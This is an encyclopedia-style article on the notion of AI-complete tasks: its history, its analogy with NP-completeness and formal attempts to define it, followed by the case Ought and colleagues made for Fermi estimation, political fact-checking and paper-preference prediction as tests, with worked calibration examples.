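# AI-complete tasks, and the case for Fermi estimation, political fact-checking and paper-preference prediction as tests of general ability

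## What "AI-complete" means and where the term came from

A task is AI-complete if solving it in full would take general, human-level intelligence. A program that could do it would amount to the machine that artificial intelligence (AI) research set out to build. The term is informal. It dates from the 1980s and is modeled on "NP-complete", an exact term from the theory of computation. Researchers have applied it to language understanding, vision and many narrower tasks.

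In 2017 and 2018, the research organisation Ought and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford chose three tasks for testing machine-learning systems. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, Ought's web page for the project, describes the three as "plausibly AI-complete".

One is Fermi estimation, which means estimating an unknown quantity by splitting it into parts that one can guess and combine. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) gives this example: is the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, less than 15 million? Someone who guesses that Moscow has about ten million people and sees that the angle is well over 100 degrees can answer "no", because the product is more than a billion.

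Political fact-checking means deciding how true a public political statement is by finding and weighing evidence. Ought uses the example of Mitt Romney's claim in a 2012 interview that, as governor of Massachusetts, he had cut the state's government rather than just slowed its growth. Anyone can guess in a few seconds whether this is true, but a confident answer takes research.

The remaining task, paper-preference prediction, is to predict how a particular researcher will rate a machine-learning paper they have not yet read. The researchers were asked, "How useful is this paper for your research?"

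### The analogy with NP-completeness

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows as the input gets bigger. A method counts as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" fast, even if finding that evidence is slow. One example is the problem of deciding whether a list of people contains a group of a given size who all know one another. Finding a group of 50 in a list of a thousand may require an enormous search, but if somebody names 50 people, a computer can check all 1,225 pairs against a record of who knows whom in an instant.

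A reduction is a method for turning any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that solving the second solves the first. Suppose a colleague has a program that checks whether a list contains 50 people who are all strangers to one another. You can use it to answer the question about acquaintances by swapping the relationships in the record, so that every pair who know each other become strangers and every pair of strangers become acquaintances. The program's answer for the new record is also the answer to the original question. The swap is fast, so a fast program for strangers gives a fast program for acquaintances.

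A problem is hard for NP if every problem in NP reduces to it by a fast recipe. It is complete for NP if it is both hard for NP and in NP. The questions about acquaintances and strangers are both NP-complete if the size of the group is part of the input. A fast method for either one would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, because we could translate the problem into that question, run the method and read off the answer.

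Stephen Cook gave the first proof that a problem is NP-complete in 1971. He showed how to write the run of any fast checking program as a logical formula, which reduces every problem in NP to deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a formula true. Later proofs were easier because reducing one known complete problem to another problem in NP was enough to show that the second was complete too.

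The term "AI-complete" borrows from complexity theory the idea of a group of very hard problems where solving one would solve the rest. At first, no actual reductions supported the term. Its early users had no exact definition of the class of AI problems and no rule for what counts as an efficient conversion of one into another. They also had no method for turning, say, the problem of steering a robot into a sentence to translate. Researchers attempted formal definitions only later.

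Part of the trouble is that many AI problems have no exact statement. In his 1990s encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Shapiro observes that nobody has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, and that there can be none for programs either. A reduction has to turn right answers to one problem into right answers to another, which requires agreement on which answers are right.

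The essay *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* gives another reason for doubt. It describes a future in which programmers call perfect classifiers as routinely as they now call a sorting routine, and says that perfect solutions "don't obviously help", even with closely related problems. By contrast, known reductions would let programmers use a perfect solver for one NP-complete problem to solve all the others. The essay is about ordinary machine-learning problems and leaves open whether solutions to harder ones would help more with each other. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that solving one AI problem would solve the rest.

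Few people who use the term have reductions in mind. According to LessWrong's *AI-complete*, an entry on an online forum that often discusses AI, people usually use the term to convey how difficult a problem is. The entry also treats "AI-hard" as a synonym. A more careful usage would follow complexity theory, so that an AI-hard task is at least as hard as an AI-complete one and might be beyond what people can do.

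### Early uses

Most accounts, including LessWrong's, credit the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining the term. Written uses appear in the late 1980s. In his 1987 doctoral thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, *Daydreaming and Computation*, Erik Mueller called daydreaming "but one more AI-complete problem" and explained that a solution to any one problem in AI would bring solutions to all the others. The thesis grew out of a project described in Mueller and Dyer (1985), *Towards a Computational Theory of Human Daydreaming*. Of the early definitions, Mueller's is the closest to the definition of NP-complete, because it covers how problems relate to each other as well as how hard each one is.

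Mallery (1988) used the word more modestly in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) report that surveys computer models of foreign-policy decisions. These models needed large amounts of text, which people had to rewrite by hand into sentences that a program could parse. According to a footnote, this was because a full solution to natural language processing requires a full solution to the AI problem, which makes the task AI-complete. Mallery expected a series of improving partial systems in the meantime, each needing less rewriting. So even in this early use, calling a task AI-complete did not mean that progress on it would be all or nothing. Mallery's acknowledgments list Montalvo among the people whose conversation shaped the work, which fits the usual story of the coinage but does not prove it.

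Many programmers first saw the term defined in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang that added it in 1991. The entry, *AI-complete*, traces the term to MIT and Stanford and applies it to problems whose solution "presupposes" the synthesis of a human-level intelligence, adding that such a problem is "just too hard". Its examples are seeing as well as a human and understanding and speaking a language as well as a human. As evidence, it cites the failure of all attempts so far, which had foundered on the amount of context and intelligence the problems seemed to require. The 2003 version dates "so far" to 2003, and a 1993 copy has the same sentences with the earlier year, so the editors updated the date over those ten years without changing the argument. That argument holds only while attempts keep failing, and programs now read and translate text that defeated earlier programs.

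### Shapiro's argument

Shapiro went further than these brief definitions and explained, area by area, why the label applies. A broad area of research is AI-complete, in this usage, if solving its problem "is equivalent to solving the entire AI problem", which means producing a generally intelligent computer program. Researchers in such an area can see their work as one approach to the whole of AI.

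This equivalence combines two claims about the task. The necessity claim is that doing the task in full requires general intelligence, so no narrower set of abilities would be enough. The sufficiency claim is that doing the task in full is sufficient for general intelligence, so a system that can do it can also do everything else.

If a task requires every part of general intelligence, then any system that can do it must have every part, so the necessity claim in its strict form implies the sufficiency claim. But arguments for necessity usually show only that a task requires some broad ability, such as wide knowledge of the world. A system could have that knowledge and still be unable to plan or learn a new trade. Even when a system has an ability, it may be able to use it only on its own task, unless someone has a reduction, which is a recipe for turning other problems into that task. The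 missing reduction therefore matters most for the sufficiency claim.

Shapiro's argument that natural language is AI-complete gives reason to think a language system needs knowledge, but it does not show that knowledge and fluency are all there is to intelligence. Shapiro says that people have put virtually all human knowledge into language, or could, and that research has shown that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge. Shapiro concludes that a complete language system will also be a complete intelligent system. A defender could answer that one can put any problem into words and ask the system to solve it, which would be a reduction of sorts. But Shapiro sets the goal at the competence of a native speaker, who can understand a question perfectly well and have no idea how to answer it.

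For learning, Shapiro argues in the opposite direction. The ultimate learning machine, if anyone ever creates it, will acquire general intelligence, so one could build a learner and "send it to school". This is a fairly good argument that learning is sufficient for general intelligence, but it depends on the learner being "ultimate". Shapiro counts every style of learning, from rote memorising to designing experiments, in every subject. The argument doesn't cover a program that learns only one kind of thing, however well.

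The argument for robotics again rests on necessity, because an intelligent robot must cope with new circumstances, which requires solving problems and learning. If learning is AI-complete, robotics would seem to be too, much as a new problem in NP inherits completeness from an old one. This follows only if the robot needs the ultimate kind of learning, and a robot that has to cope with a changing warehouse needs much less.

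Whether the remaining areas are AI-complete depends even more on how broadly one defines them. Shapiro says that knowledge representation and reasoning, the study of how to store facts and derive new ones from them, together "can be seen to be" both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, but gives no argument for either claim. Problem solving and search qualify because one may view anything that AI researchers investigate as a problem to be solved. This is true, but it makes the area as large as AI by definition, and it doesn't make a program that searches well in one space of solutions any more capable.

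Shapiro is most candid about vision, which he counts as AI-complete only if "interpreting" an image is taken "broadly enough". In that broad sense, interpreting an image may require general intelligence, and doing it correctly implies general intelligence. The article includes a printed page of text among the scenes a viewer might face. If interpreting that page means understanding what it says, then vision includes all of language understanding, and the conclusion follows easily. If it means recognising the letters, the argument gives no reason to think that general intelligence is involved.

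The same choice arises for the three tasks that Ought picked. Fermi estimation, for example, could mean answering a fixed list of questions or answering future questions on any subject. The more broadly a task is defined, the more plausible it is to call it AI-complete, and the harder it is to show with a finite test that a system can do the whole task.

### Calibration and mean squared error

Since nobody expected a program to solve such tasks completely, the researchers also cared about whether its stated confidence showed which answers to trust. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right. For example, about three quarters of the statements that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 75% chance of being true turn out to be true. Ought describes a calibrated system as one that "knows what it knows", and wanted systems to stay calibrated on questions unlike any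 they had been given before.

Evans and colleagues asked people for the probability that a statement was true and scored the answers by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the probability given and the actual value, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. Suppose three people judge the same four statements, which all seem likely to be true, but only three of them are.

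| Probability given to each statement | Squared errors | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.0625, 0.0625, 0.0625, 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 50% | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |

The person who was certain every time was right about three statements out of four, but did no better than the one who always said 50%, because one confident mistake cancelled the advantage. In general, if a fraction *q* of the statements are true and a forecaster gives each of them probability *p*, the mean squared error is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the measure rewards forecasters for reporting the confidence they actually have.

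Calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell true statements from false ones. If half the statements in a set are true, a forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25. To score well below that, the forecaster must also assign higher probabilities to the true statements than to the false ones.

Mean squared error can also measure how well a program predicts a person's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If someone settles on 70% and the program predicted 50%, the squared error is 0.04. People often give answers between 0% and 100%, so a program that always predicts 50% will usually score better than 0.25 on this version of the task, and 0.25 is no longer the score for knowing nothing.

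## Theory: attempts to define and prove AI-completeness

The first people to call tasks AI-complete had no reductions to support the comparison with NP-completeness. From 2003 onwards, several computer scientists tried to supply some, or at least to define an AI problem precisely enough for others to do so. They had little theory to build on. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) contrast AI with aircraft design, where an engineer can change the wind speed in a simulation and know what the change means for the aircraft. AI researchers choose their tasks case by case and have no general way to relate a result on a board game to one on question answering.

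### Hard because researchers agree that it is

One definition came from computer security. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) wanted tests that most people pass and current programs fail, such as reading a distorted word before opening an email account. They saw no way to prove that programs would always fail such a test, because they regarded the human brain as a program that passes it. So, as cryptographers do, they assumed that some problem is hard and proved that any program that passes the test could be used to solve that problem.

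Von Ahn and colleagues define an AI problem as a set of instances, a probability distribution over them and a function that gives the right answer to each. Some people must be able to answer correctly with a probability above a chosen level, δ. A program solves the problem if it is right with probability at least δ and always answers within a time limit, τ. The problem is hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find. For example, if δ is 0.9 and τ is one second, reading distorted words is a hard problem as long as no program can read at least 90% of them correctly while taking at most a second on each, and experts agree that such a program would be hard to write.

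A problem can meet this definition without having much to do with general intelligence, and it stops counting as hard as soon as somebody writes a program that solves it. By the time the paper appeared, Jitendra Malik and Greg Mori had a program that passed Yahoo's distorted-word test about 80% of the time. Von Ahn and colleagues wrote that their definition "should not be inspected with a philosophical eye", and that they wanted only to capture some problems that experts would accept as hard.

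They did prove a reduction between two different tasks, though. One task is to recover an original picture from a distorted copy, given a known collection of *N* pictures. The other is a matching test, in which a program sees a picture and a distorted picture and has to say whether the second came from the first. The test continues until the program either passes by recognising a matching pair or fails by making a mistake.

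Suppose somebody has a program that passes the matching test with probability η. To recover the original of a distorted picture, they can compare it with every picture in the collection, keep the ones that the program calls a match, and choose one of those at random. Von Ahn and colleagues prove that this finds the original with probability at least

η / (1 + 2*N*(1 − η)).

With 1,000 pictures and a program that passes 99.9% of the time, the guarantee is about 33%. At 99%, it drops to about 5%, because even a small error rate produces many false matches over a thousand comparisons. The reduction is valid, but a very good solution to one task guarantees only a poor solution to the other.

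### Dividing the work between a person and a machine

In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) proposed classifying problems with a model of computation that includes a human. They hoped this would make progress measurable across the whole field of AI, because existing measures were specific to each problem. Amir wanted a theory that relates the fundamental problems of AI to each other, according to *Eyal Amir*, a University of Illinois page about the research.

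Their model is a human-assisted Turing machine, which is the standard mathematical model of a computer plus a person the machine can consult. This person, called a human oracle, is assumed to answer any question people can answer. Šekrst (2020) explains in *AI-Completeness* that the work needed to solve a problem in this model is described by a pair of growth rates: how fast the person's work grows with the size of the problem, and how fast the machine's work grows. For optical character recognition, which turns an image of text into text a computer can process, the pair is probably "constant" and "polynomial". The person would do a fixed amount of work however long the text is, and the machine would do the rest.

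The Turing test requires more work from the person. A judge converses in writing with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. If the machine passes every message to a person and returns the replies, the amount of work the person does in a conversation of *n* sentences depends on what they remember.

| Assumption | Person's work grows like | Machine's work grows like |
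|---|---|---|
| The person remembers the conversation | *n* | *n* |
| The machine resends the whole conversation each time | *n* | *n*² |
| The machine resends it, and the person's reading time counts | *n*² | *n*² |

The squares come from the repetition. If the machine resends everything at each step of a 100-sentence conversation, it transmits 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 sentences.

This is useful for describing partial automation, because a task becomes more automated as the person's share shrinks. *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation* (Crouser, Hescott and Chang, 2014) uses a similar idea to compare systems that rely on human work as part of an algorithm. But the measured amounts of human and machine work depend heavily on what counts as one step for the person. *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (Yampolskiy, 2012) lists the versions of the human oracle that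 Shahaf and Amir considered. In the simplest, the person answers any question within their ability in constant time, so transcribing a whole handwritten book could count as a single step. In another, the person takes longer to answer longer questions, which avoids this problem but requires measuring how human effort grows with the length of the question. In others, the person is right only some of the time, or does better when paid.

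### Yampolskiy's three classes

Yampolskiy set out to do for AI what the theory of NP-completeness had done for computer science. He again starts with a human oracle, which he defines as a function that can compute anything "computable by the union of all human minds". It takes a string of text or data and returns another string. He calls this version HumanBest, and also describes HumanAverage, which returns the average decision of all human minds.

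An AI problem is any problem that the human oracle can solve. Yampolskiy then defines three classes:

- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time algorithm can convert any other AI problem into it.
- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time. People need not be able to solve it.
- A problem is AI-easy if a computer could solve it in polynomial time with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

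"Easy" here means "no harder than an AI problem", so every AI-complete problem is also AI-easy. Complexity theory counts "polynomial time" as fast.

The definitions of AI-hard and AI-easy use a broader kind of reduction than converting a single instance of one problem into an instance of another. *Towards a Framework for Comparing the Complexity of Robotic Tasks* (2022) gives the standard definition: problem A reduces to problem B if one can solve every instance of A with an oracle for B. A program may call the oracle many times and combine the answers. The paper also proposes a version for robots, to define exactly when one robotic task is as hard as another.

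In 2013 Yampolskiy added the class of C-complete problems, which involve artificially reproducing a mind's internal states, such as pain. According to Šekrst, the oracle for this class takes an input and produces no output except a new state in itself. The class therefore concerns consciousness more than ability, and it has no bearing on whether a test of estimation or fact-checking measures general intelligence.

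### The proof that the Turing test is AI-complete

Yampolskiy treats the Turing test as the first AI-complete problem, from which later proofs can start. Cook's problem about logical formulas has the same role for NP.

The proof must show that the Turing test is an AI problem, meaning that the human oracle can solve it. Yampolskiy says this follows trivially, because the test checks for human-like performance and the oracle produces human-level performance by definition.

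Yampolskiy's proof also has to show that every other AI problem converts into the Turing test. Any problem that the human oracle can solve has an input string, which states the problem, and an output string, which states the solution. The input can serve as a question in a Turing test and the output as the expected answer. This conversion only copies strings, which takes polynomial time, so he concludes that the Turing test is AI-complete.

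The next reduction is from the Turing test to question answering. A program can turn each of the judge's remarks into a question, send it to a question-answering oracle and use the answer as its reply. Yampolskiy adds that the questions must be able to include information from earlier ones. Without that, IBM's Watson, which had recently beaten human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy, could do the task. But a program can always paste the whole conversation into a single question and ask what a person would say next. The difficulty therefore depends on how much a question may contain, and Jeopardy questions are short.

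Yampolskiy then reduces question answering to speech understanding. Text-to-speech software reads each written question aloud, and an oracle for speech understanding answers it. This works only if understanding speech includes answering the questions one hears, since a system that only transcribes speech would return the question. Shapiro's argument about vision similarly depends on how broadly one reads "interpreting".

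### Which human does the oracle stand for?

The proof changes its standard of human ability partway through. The class of AI problems contains everything that HumanBest can solve, including problems that only a handful of specialists can solve. But a machine can pass a Turing test by talking like an ordinary person, who would answer a question about algebraic topology with "I have no idea" and leave the problem unsolved. When Yampolskiy later reduces the Turing test to programming, he requires a reply that the judge could not tell from the reply of "an average human".

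One could repair the proof by requiring the machine to match the best human on every question, but then no actual person would pass, and the test would no longer be Turing's. One could also define AI problems by HumanAverage, which would make the proof more consistent but the conclusion much weaker. Solving an AI-complete problem would then give a machine all the abilities of the average person, which don't include most of what specialists do.

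The "union of all human minds" also cannot be defined mathematically without specifying how much time the people have and whether they may use paper, and these choices completely change the theory.

If the human oracle has unlimited time and paper, it can solve every problem that a computer can, because a patient person can carry out any computer program by hand. If it can solve nothing more, then no problem is AI-complete. A computer could solve an AI-complete problem within some number of steps, however large, and every other solvable problem would convert into it quickly. That would put a ceiling on how long any solvable problem takes. The time hierarchy theorem, a basic result in complexity theory, rules out such a ceiling.

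Now suppose the oracle consists of real people with one lifetime each. They can read questions only up to some maximum length, so the oracle can answer only a finite number of them. A computer could in principle store all the answers in a table. Polynomial time limits how fast the work grows as questions get longer, but not the size of a fixed table. The conversion program could therefore look up the answer to the original question and pass on a trivial instance of the other problem with the same answer. Under this reading, almost any yes-or-no problem that people can solve would be AI-complete, including whether a chess position is checkmate.

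Yampolskiy seems to prefer the second reading. The paper describes unaided human intelligence as incapable of computation with large numbers or a lot of memory, and it limits the computer's help to converting data into a form that people can take in. But on this reading, a polynomial time limit means very little. Von Ahn and colleagues avoided this problem by setting a fixed time limit and noting that AI problems, as they defined them, do not deal with how running time grows with problem size. A cryptographer who fears that someone can factor 1,024-bit numbers can switch to 2,048-bit numbers, but a common-sense question has no comparable size to increase.

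*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) raises a similar objection to an attempted proof that machine learning cannot produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). The proof tried to show by reduction that learning to behave like a human is computationally intractable, but it relied on the distribution of situations and behaviour observed in humans, which nobody had defined rigorously. Without a definition, no one can prove that a mathematical problem reduces to a problem about this distribution, although it might be possible to test such a claim by experiment. The same gap undermines proofs that a task is equivalent to human-level AI.

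### A reduction that copies the question

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains how a reduction can prove too little. If polynomial-time conversions are allowed, almost every problem in P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, is complete for P, because the conversion can solve the problem itself. Complexity theorists therefore allow only conversions too weak to do that. Similarly, the claim that playing chess is equivalent to simulating a waterfall has content only if the program that translates between the two could do neither by itself.

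The Turing-test proof meets this standard, since copying a string is far too weak an operation to solve anything. But the proof is uninformative because the Turing test already contains every question that a judge can put to a person, so reducing a question to the test just means asking it there.

NP also has a problem of this kind, which is to decide, given a checking program, an input and a time limit, whether any piece of evidence would make the program accept within the limit. This problem is NP-complete almost by definition, because every problem in NP comes with a checking program. Cook showed that a problem about logical formulas, which does not involve programs, is just as hard. Yampolskiy's proof corresponds to the first of these results. A proof that matched Cook's would have to start with a task that does not already include answering arbitrary questions and show how a solution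 to it could be used to answer them.

### Chess and programming

Yampolskiy's rule of thumb for finding other AI-complete problems is to check whether an instance of the problem could encode any question from a Turing test, and whether the solution to that instance would give the answer. Chess fails because a starting position on a standard board holds too little information to encode most Turing-test questions. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 13⁶⁴ arrangements, enough to encode about 237 bits, or roughly 30 characters of text.

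The argument is sound for an ordinary board, but it rests on the board's size rather than the kind of thinking that chess requires. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that any problem a computer can solve in exponential time can be converted quickly into a chess position on a large enough board. If a computer could do in exponential time what people do, a perfect player of this larger game could in theory answer any question that people can. But building the position would first require a program that answers the question, however slowly, so room to encode a question is necessary for a useful reduction but not sufficient.

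For programming, Yampolskiy imagines a system that receives a description in ordinary language and writes code that meets every requirement, stated or implied. For example, a student asked to write a tic-tac-toe program doesn't need to be told that each move should take less than a minute. Yampolskiy wrote that no program could write code this way outside strictly restricted domains, but that is no longer true.

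The reduction again starts from the Turing test. For each remark *S* by the judge, the system must write a program that responds to *S* with a statement nobody could tell from an average human's, and the program's output goes to the judge. Programming is therefore at least as hard as the Turing test. Yampolskiy classes it as AI-hard rather than AI-complete because some programming assignments, such as "Write a program to pass Turing Test", may be beyond people.

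This reduction is valid, but it makes almost no use of programming. Since *S* is fixed, the ideal solution is one line of code that prints a suitable reply. All the difficulty lies in choosing the reply, so the system needs to be good at conversation and barely needs to know how to code. The reason for keeping programming out of the AI-complete class is also weak. Yampolskiy says only that the example is "not known" to be solvable by people, so the classification could change as soon as a team wrote the program.

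### When a good approximation is enough

Šekrst accepts that nobody has fully formalised AI-completeness and argues that AI may not need exact solutions anyway. In the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points, people's routes are usually close to the best known, even though the problem's yes-or-no version is NP-complete. Finding the best settings for even a three-node neural network is also very hard in theory, yet engineers train enormous networks that work well. Šekrst asks why we should require perfection from AI when human ability, our model of intelligence, is far from perfect.

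This is a good reason to think that a proof of AI-completeness would not show that a task is out of reach in practice. It also weakens the claim that solving one AI-complete task would solve the rest, because a reduction usually carries over exact solutions but may carry over nothing useful from approximate ones.

Suppose we want the smallest group from a list of 1,000 people such that every pair of acquaintances has at least one member in the group. The people outside the group are then all strangers to each other, so finding the smallest group also finds the largest set of mutual strangers. If the smallest group has 500 people, it leaves 500 strangers. A group twice that size is within a factor of two of the best answer to the first problem, but it contains all 1,000 people, so it is useless for finding mutual strangers.

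In the picture-matching result of von Ahn and colleagues, likewise, a 99% pass rate on one task guarantees only about 5% on the other. A proof that perfect estimation or fact-checking is AI-complete would therefore guarantee nothing about how a system that does either very well, but not perfectly, would perform on other tasks.

### General over which tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "general intelligence" has no definite meaning until one specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. The term "human-level" doesn't specify these, because people differ greatly in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no standard set of tasks or fixed amount of resources for comparing them with a machine.

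Majumdar's central proof uses a system that does well at one task and badly at another. The system meets the standard if only the first task comes up, but fails if only the second does. The system is the same in both cases, so generality can't be a property of the system alone. Majumdar also shows that the lowest average score a system can get, over all possible mixtures of a finite set of tasks, is its score on its worst task.

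Majumdar also proves that a change in the mixture of tasks can make a system stop meeting the standard. Suppose the standard allows a system to fail on up to 5% of tasks, and the system always fails one particular task. If that task grows to 6% of the mixture, the system no longer meets the standard. Majumdar concludes that arbitrarily small changes can have this effect, but the proof covers only changes larger than the allowed failure rate. A smaller change would be enough for a system already close to the limit.

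These results are close to the observation that an average depends on what one averages over. They still allow a sensible standard of general ability based on a broad and realistic mixture of tasks, but somebody has to choose the mixture, because a phrase like "any question a human can answer" doesn't specify one.

### Encoding questions in the three tasks

Yampolskiy did not apply the encoding test to Fermi estimation, political fact-checking or paper-preference prediction, so the reductions that follow extend the published theory.

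Political fact-checking is the easiest case, because one can restate any yes-or-no question as a claim to verify. For example, "Is 7,919 a prime number?" becomes "7,919 is a prime number", which a senator could say in a speech. Longer answers require more claims. To find a reply to a judge's remark in a Turing test, one can first check the claim "Some acceptable reply to this remark begins with a letter from A to M", then keep halving the possibilities until only one letter is left. One can then find each following character in the same way, including the text found so far in each claim. With a set of 32 characters, each character takes five claims, so 1,000 claims produce a reply of 200 characters. The number of claims is proportional to the length of the reply, so this is a polynomial-time reduction.

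For Fermi estimation, a yes-or-no question can be turned into a quantity. For example, the quantity could be a million if 7,919 is prime and one if it is not. An estimate that is off by a factor of 100 would still correctly show whether the quantity is more than a thousand, so the method of halving the possibilities works as before. But nobody can estimate this quantity by splitting it into parts, which is the skill that Fermi estimation is meant to test. The reduction no longer works if the task includes only quantities that people can usefully split up.

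Paper-preference prediction is harder to use in this way, since the right answer is whatever rating a particular person gives. Suppose a paper makes a single claim, and a researcher has promised to call it useful if the claim is true and useless if it is false. A perfect prediction of the rating then shows whether the researcher would judge the claim true. Without the promise, the rating also depends on the researcher's interests, and a correct proof in an unrelated field may get the lowest score. Even with the promise, the reduction covers only questions that this researcher can answer. Covering everything that people know would require finding a suitable researcher for every question and getting all of them to make the same promise.

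### Open-ended tasks and fixed sets of questions

All three reductions need an open-ended task, one whose future instances may be about anything. They work by inventing instances as needed, such as a senator's claim about the first letter of an acceptable reply. A reduction can't add instances to a fixed set of questions, which has the same limitation as the chessboard, usually to a greater degree. A program can get a perfect score on 1,000 true-or-false statements by storing 1,000 bits, and no reduction can turn that score into an ability to answer other questions.

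A fixed set can still provide statistical evidence if the questions are new to the system and are drawn at random from a larger source. If a system correctly judges 1,000 claims drawn at random from everything politicians said in a year, a researcher can be 95% confident that its error rate on claims from that source is below about 0.3%. But politicians almost never make the kind of claim that the reduction requires, so the system could get every such claim wrong and its error rate on the year's claims would hardly change.

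## The case made for the three tasks

Evans and colleagues started from a practical problem with machine learning, which could copy judgments that people make at a glance but was unreliable at predicting those that take people hours. They did not try to prove that Fermi estimation, political fact-checking and paper-preference prediction are AI-complete.

In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016), Andrew Ng, who then led AI work at the Chinese company Baidu, gave business executives a rule of thumb. He wrote that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, such as spotting suspicious behaviour on security video.

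Such tasks are easy to do, and labelling enough examples to train a program on them takes little time. Ng wrote that a photo-tagging program needs tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures. At one second per label, a person could label 100,000 pictures in about 28 hours. Ought estimated that a careful judgment of a politician's claim could take five hours. At that rate, 100,000 judgments would take one person about 250 years of full-time work.

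Evans and colleagues call a judgment fast if it is easy for most people and takes them roughly 30 seconds or less. A slow judgment, such as a jury's verdict or a doctor's advice after a thorough examination, may involve long reasoning, research, experiments or discussion. The distinction depends on time and the use of outside information rather than on the kind of thinking involved, since people can do a little analysis in a few seconds.

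One way to avoid collecting slow judgments is to train a system on fast ones and hope that they are close enough. Evans and colleagues describe a student looking for video lectures on recent Chinese history. A site that learns from clicks and likes will recommend lectures that appeal to people quickly, including some full of errors that another student would find by tracking down the sources. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, the slides for a 2017 workshop talk, Evans predicted that a system optimised for easily collected signals might at first do well when measured against people's slow judgments, but would eventually diverge from them.

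The project instead proposed collecting many fast judgments and a few slow ones, then training an algorithm to predict when a quick guess is likely to hold up after further thought. In an example from the slides, Alice gives Romney's claim about cutting government a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds, 20% after about five minutes and 0% after long research. Other people's answers also help the algorithm make predictions, much as a film service predicts one viewer's rating from the ratings of similar viewers.

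Evans also suggested showing the system Alice's early guesses about the question it has to predict, to reduce the problem of AI-completeness. This makes the test easier, but also a weaker measure of general ability, because a system that sees Alice drop from 50% to 20% can predict a low final answer without understanding the claim. Evans listed prediction without this help as future work.

### Why each task seemed to need general intelligence

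Ought chose Fermi estimation because solving new problems takes general scientific reasoning. Evans and colleagues give the example of estimating the mass of the atmosphere. One could start from air pressure at sea level, which comes from the weight of the air above, about ten tonnes per square metre. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the atmosphere has a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁸ kilograms. The next question might need knowledge of biology or film budgets. The argument depends on the questions being new, as in a job interview, because somebody who has memorised the answer doesn't need to reason.

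The case for political fact-checking is that it takes extensive research and broad knowledge of the world. Claims may concern economics, global warming or foreign relations, and a fact-checker has to interpret their wording. To check Romney's claim, for example, they have to decide whether "cut" refers to spending or staff, and whether to adjust for inflation, before looking for the figures.

Predicting what a researcher will think of a new paper requires understanding both the paper's technical details and the researcher. For example, some researchers want detailed proofs, while others prefer an explanation in words.

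These arguments describe how a careful person would do each task in full, but they don't rule out shortcuts on many individual questions. A program could judge some political claims correctly by learning which speakers are often wrong, and could predict some ratings from a paper's topic alone. Evans and colleagues say only that "some problem instances" depend on patterns that the algorithms of the time could not capture.

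### The four criteria

Evans and colleagues list four properties that made Fermi estimation and political fact-checking suitable:

- A generalised version of the task is AI-complete. "Generalised" refers to the open-ended task, and not to the couple of thousand questions in each dataset.
- Fast judgments are informative about slow ones, although some questions are too hard to answer quickly.
- People can make progress by thinking analytically or gathering evidence. Participants could use a search engine for political claims but not for Fermi questions, where looking up the quantities would have made the task trivial.
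- The true answer is available, so researchers can check whether extra time makes people more accurate.

Only the requirement of AI-completeness concerns general intelligence. The others make the experiment practical, but the requirement for fast judgments works against AI-completeness, because the more a system can learn from a quick guess, the less it has to work out for itself.

Existing datasets did not meet these needs. Film reviews, court verdicts and reviewers' scores for academic papers all record slow judgments, but none includes the same person's fast judgment of the same case. They also don't record how long each judgment took, which for a paper review could be ten minutes or two hours.

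Paper-preference prediction fails the last criterion, because the same paper can be more useful to one researcher than to another. ThinkAgain, the web app that Ought used to collect judgments, showed participants how accurate and well calibrated they were on Fermi questions and political claims. For machine-learning papers, it could only offer recommendations.

The researchers deliberately made the paper task subjective, asking how useful each paper was for the person's own research rather than whether a conference should accept it. Evans explained in his slides that the project was "ultimately interested" in slow judgments that depend on preferences, as many judgments about advice and recommendations do. Preferences also leave more individual variation to predict, because people who research a factual claim well tend to reach the same answer, while two equally careful researchers can want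 quite different papers. Too few volunteers rated papers for the team to use the results, but Evans and colleagues thought a variant of the task was worth trying.

### Truth, verdict and opinion

A system that judges political claims could aim at three different targets: whether the claim is true, what a professional fact-checker decided, or what one particular person concludes after some research. These usually agree, but a system that does well on one may do badly on another. Suppose a claim is true, a fact-checker has mistakenly rated it false, and Alice settles on a 70% chance that it is true. Three systems would get these squared errors:

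| System's answer | Scored against the truth (100%) | Scored against the fact-checker (0%) | Scored against Alice (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0625 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

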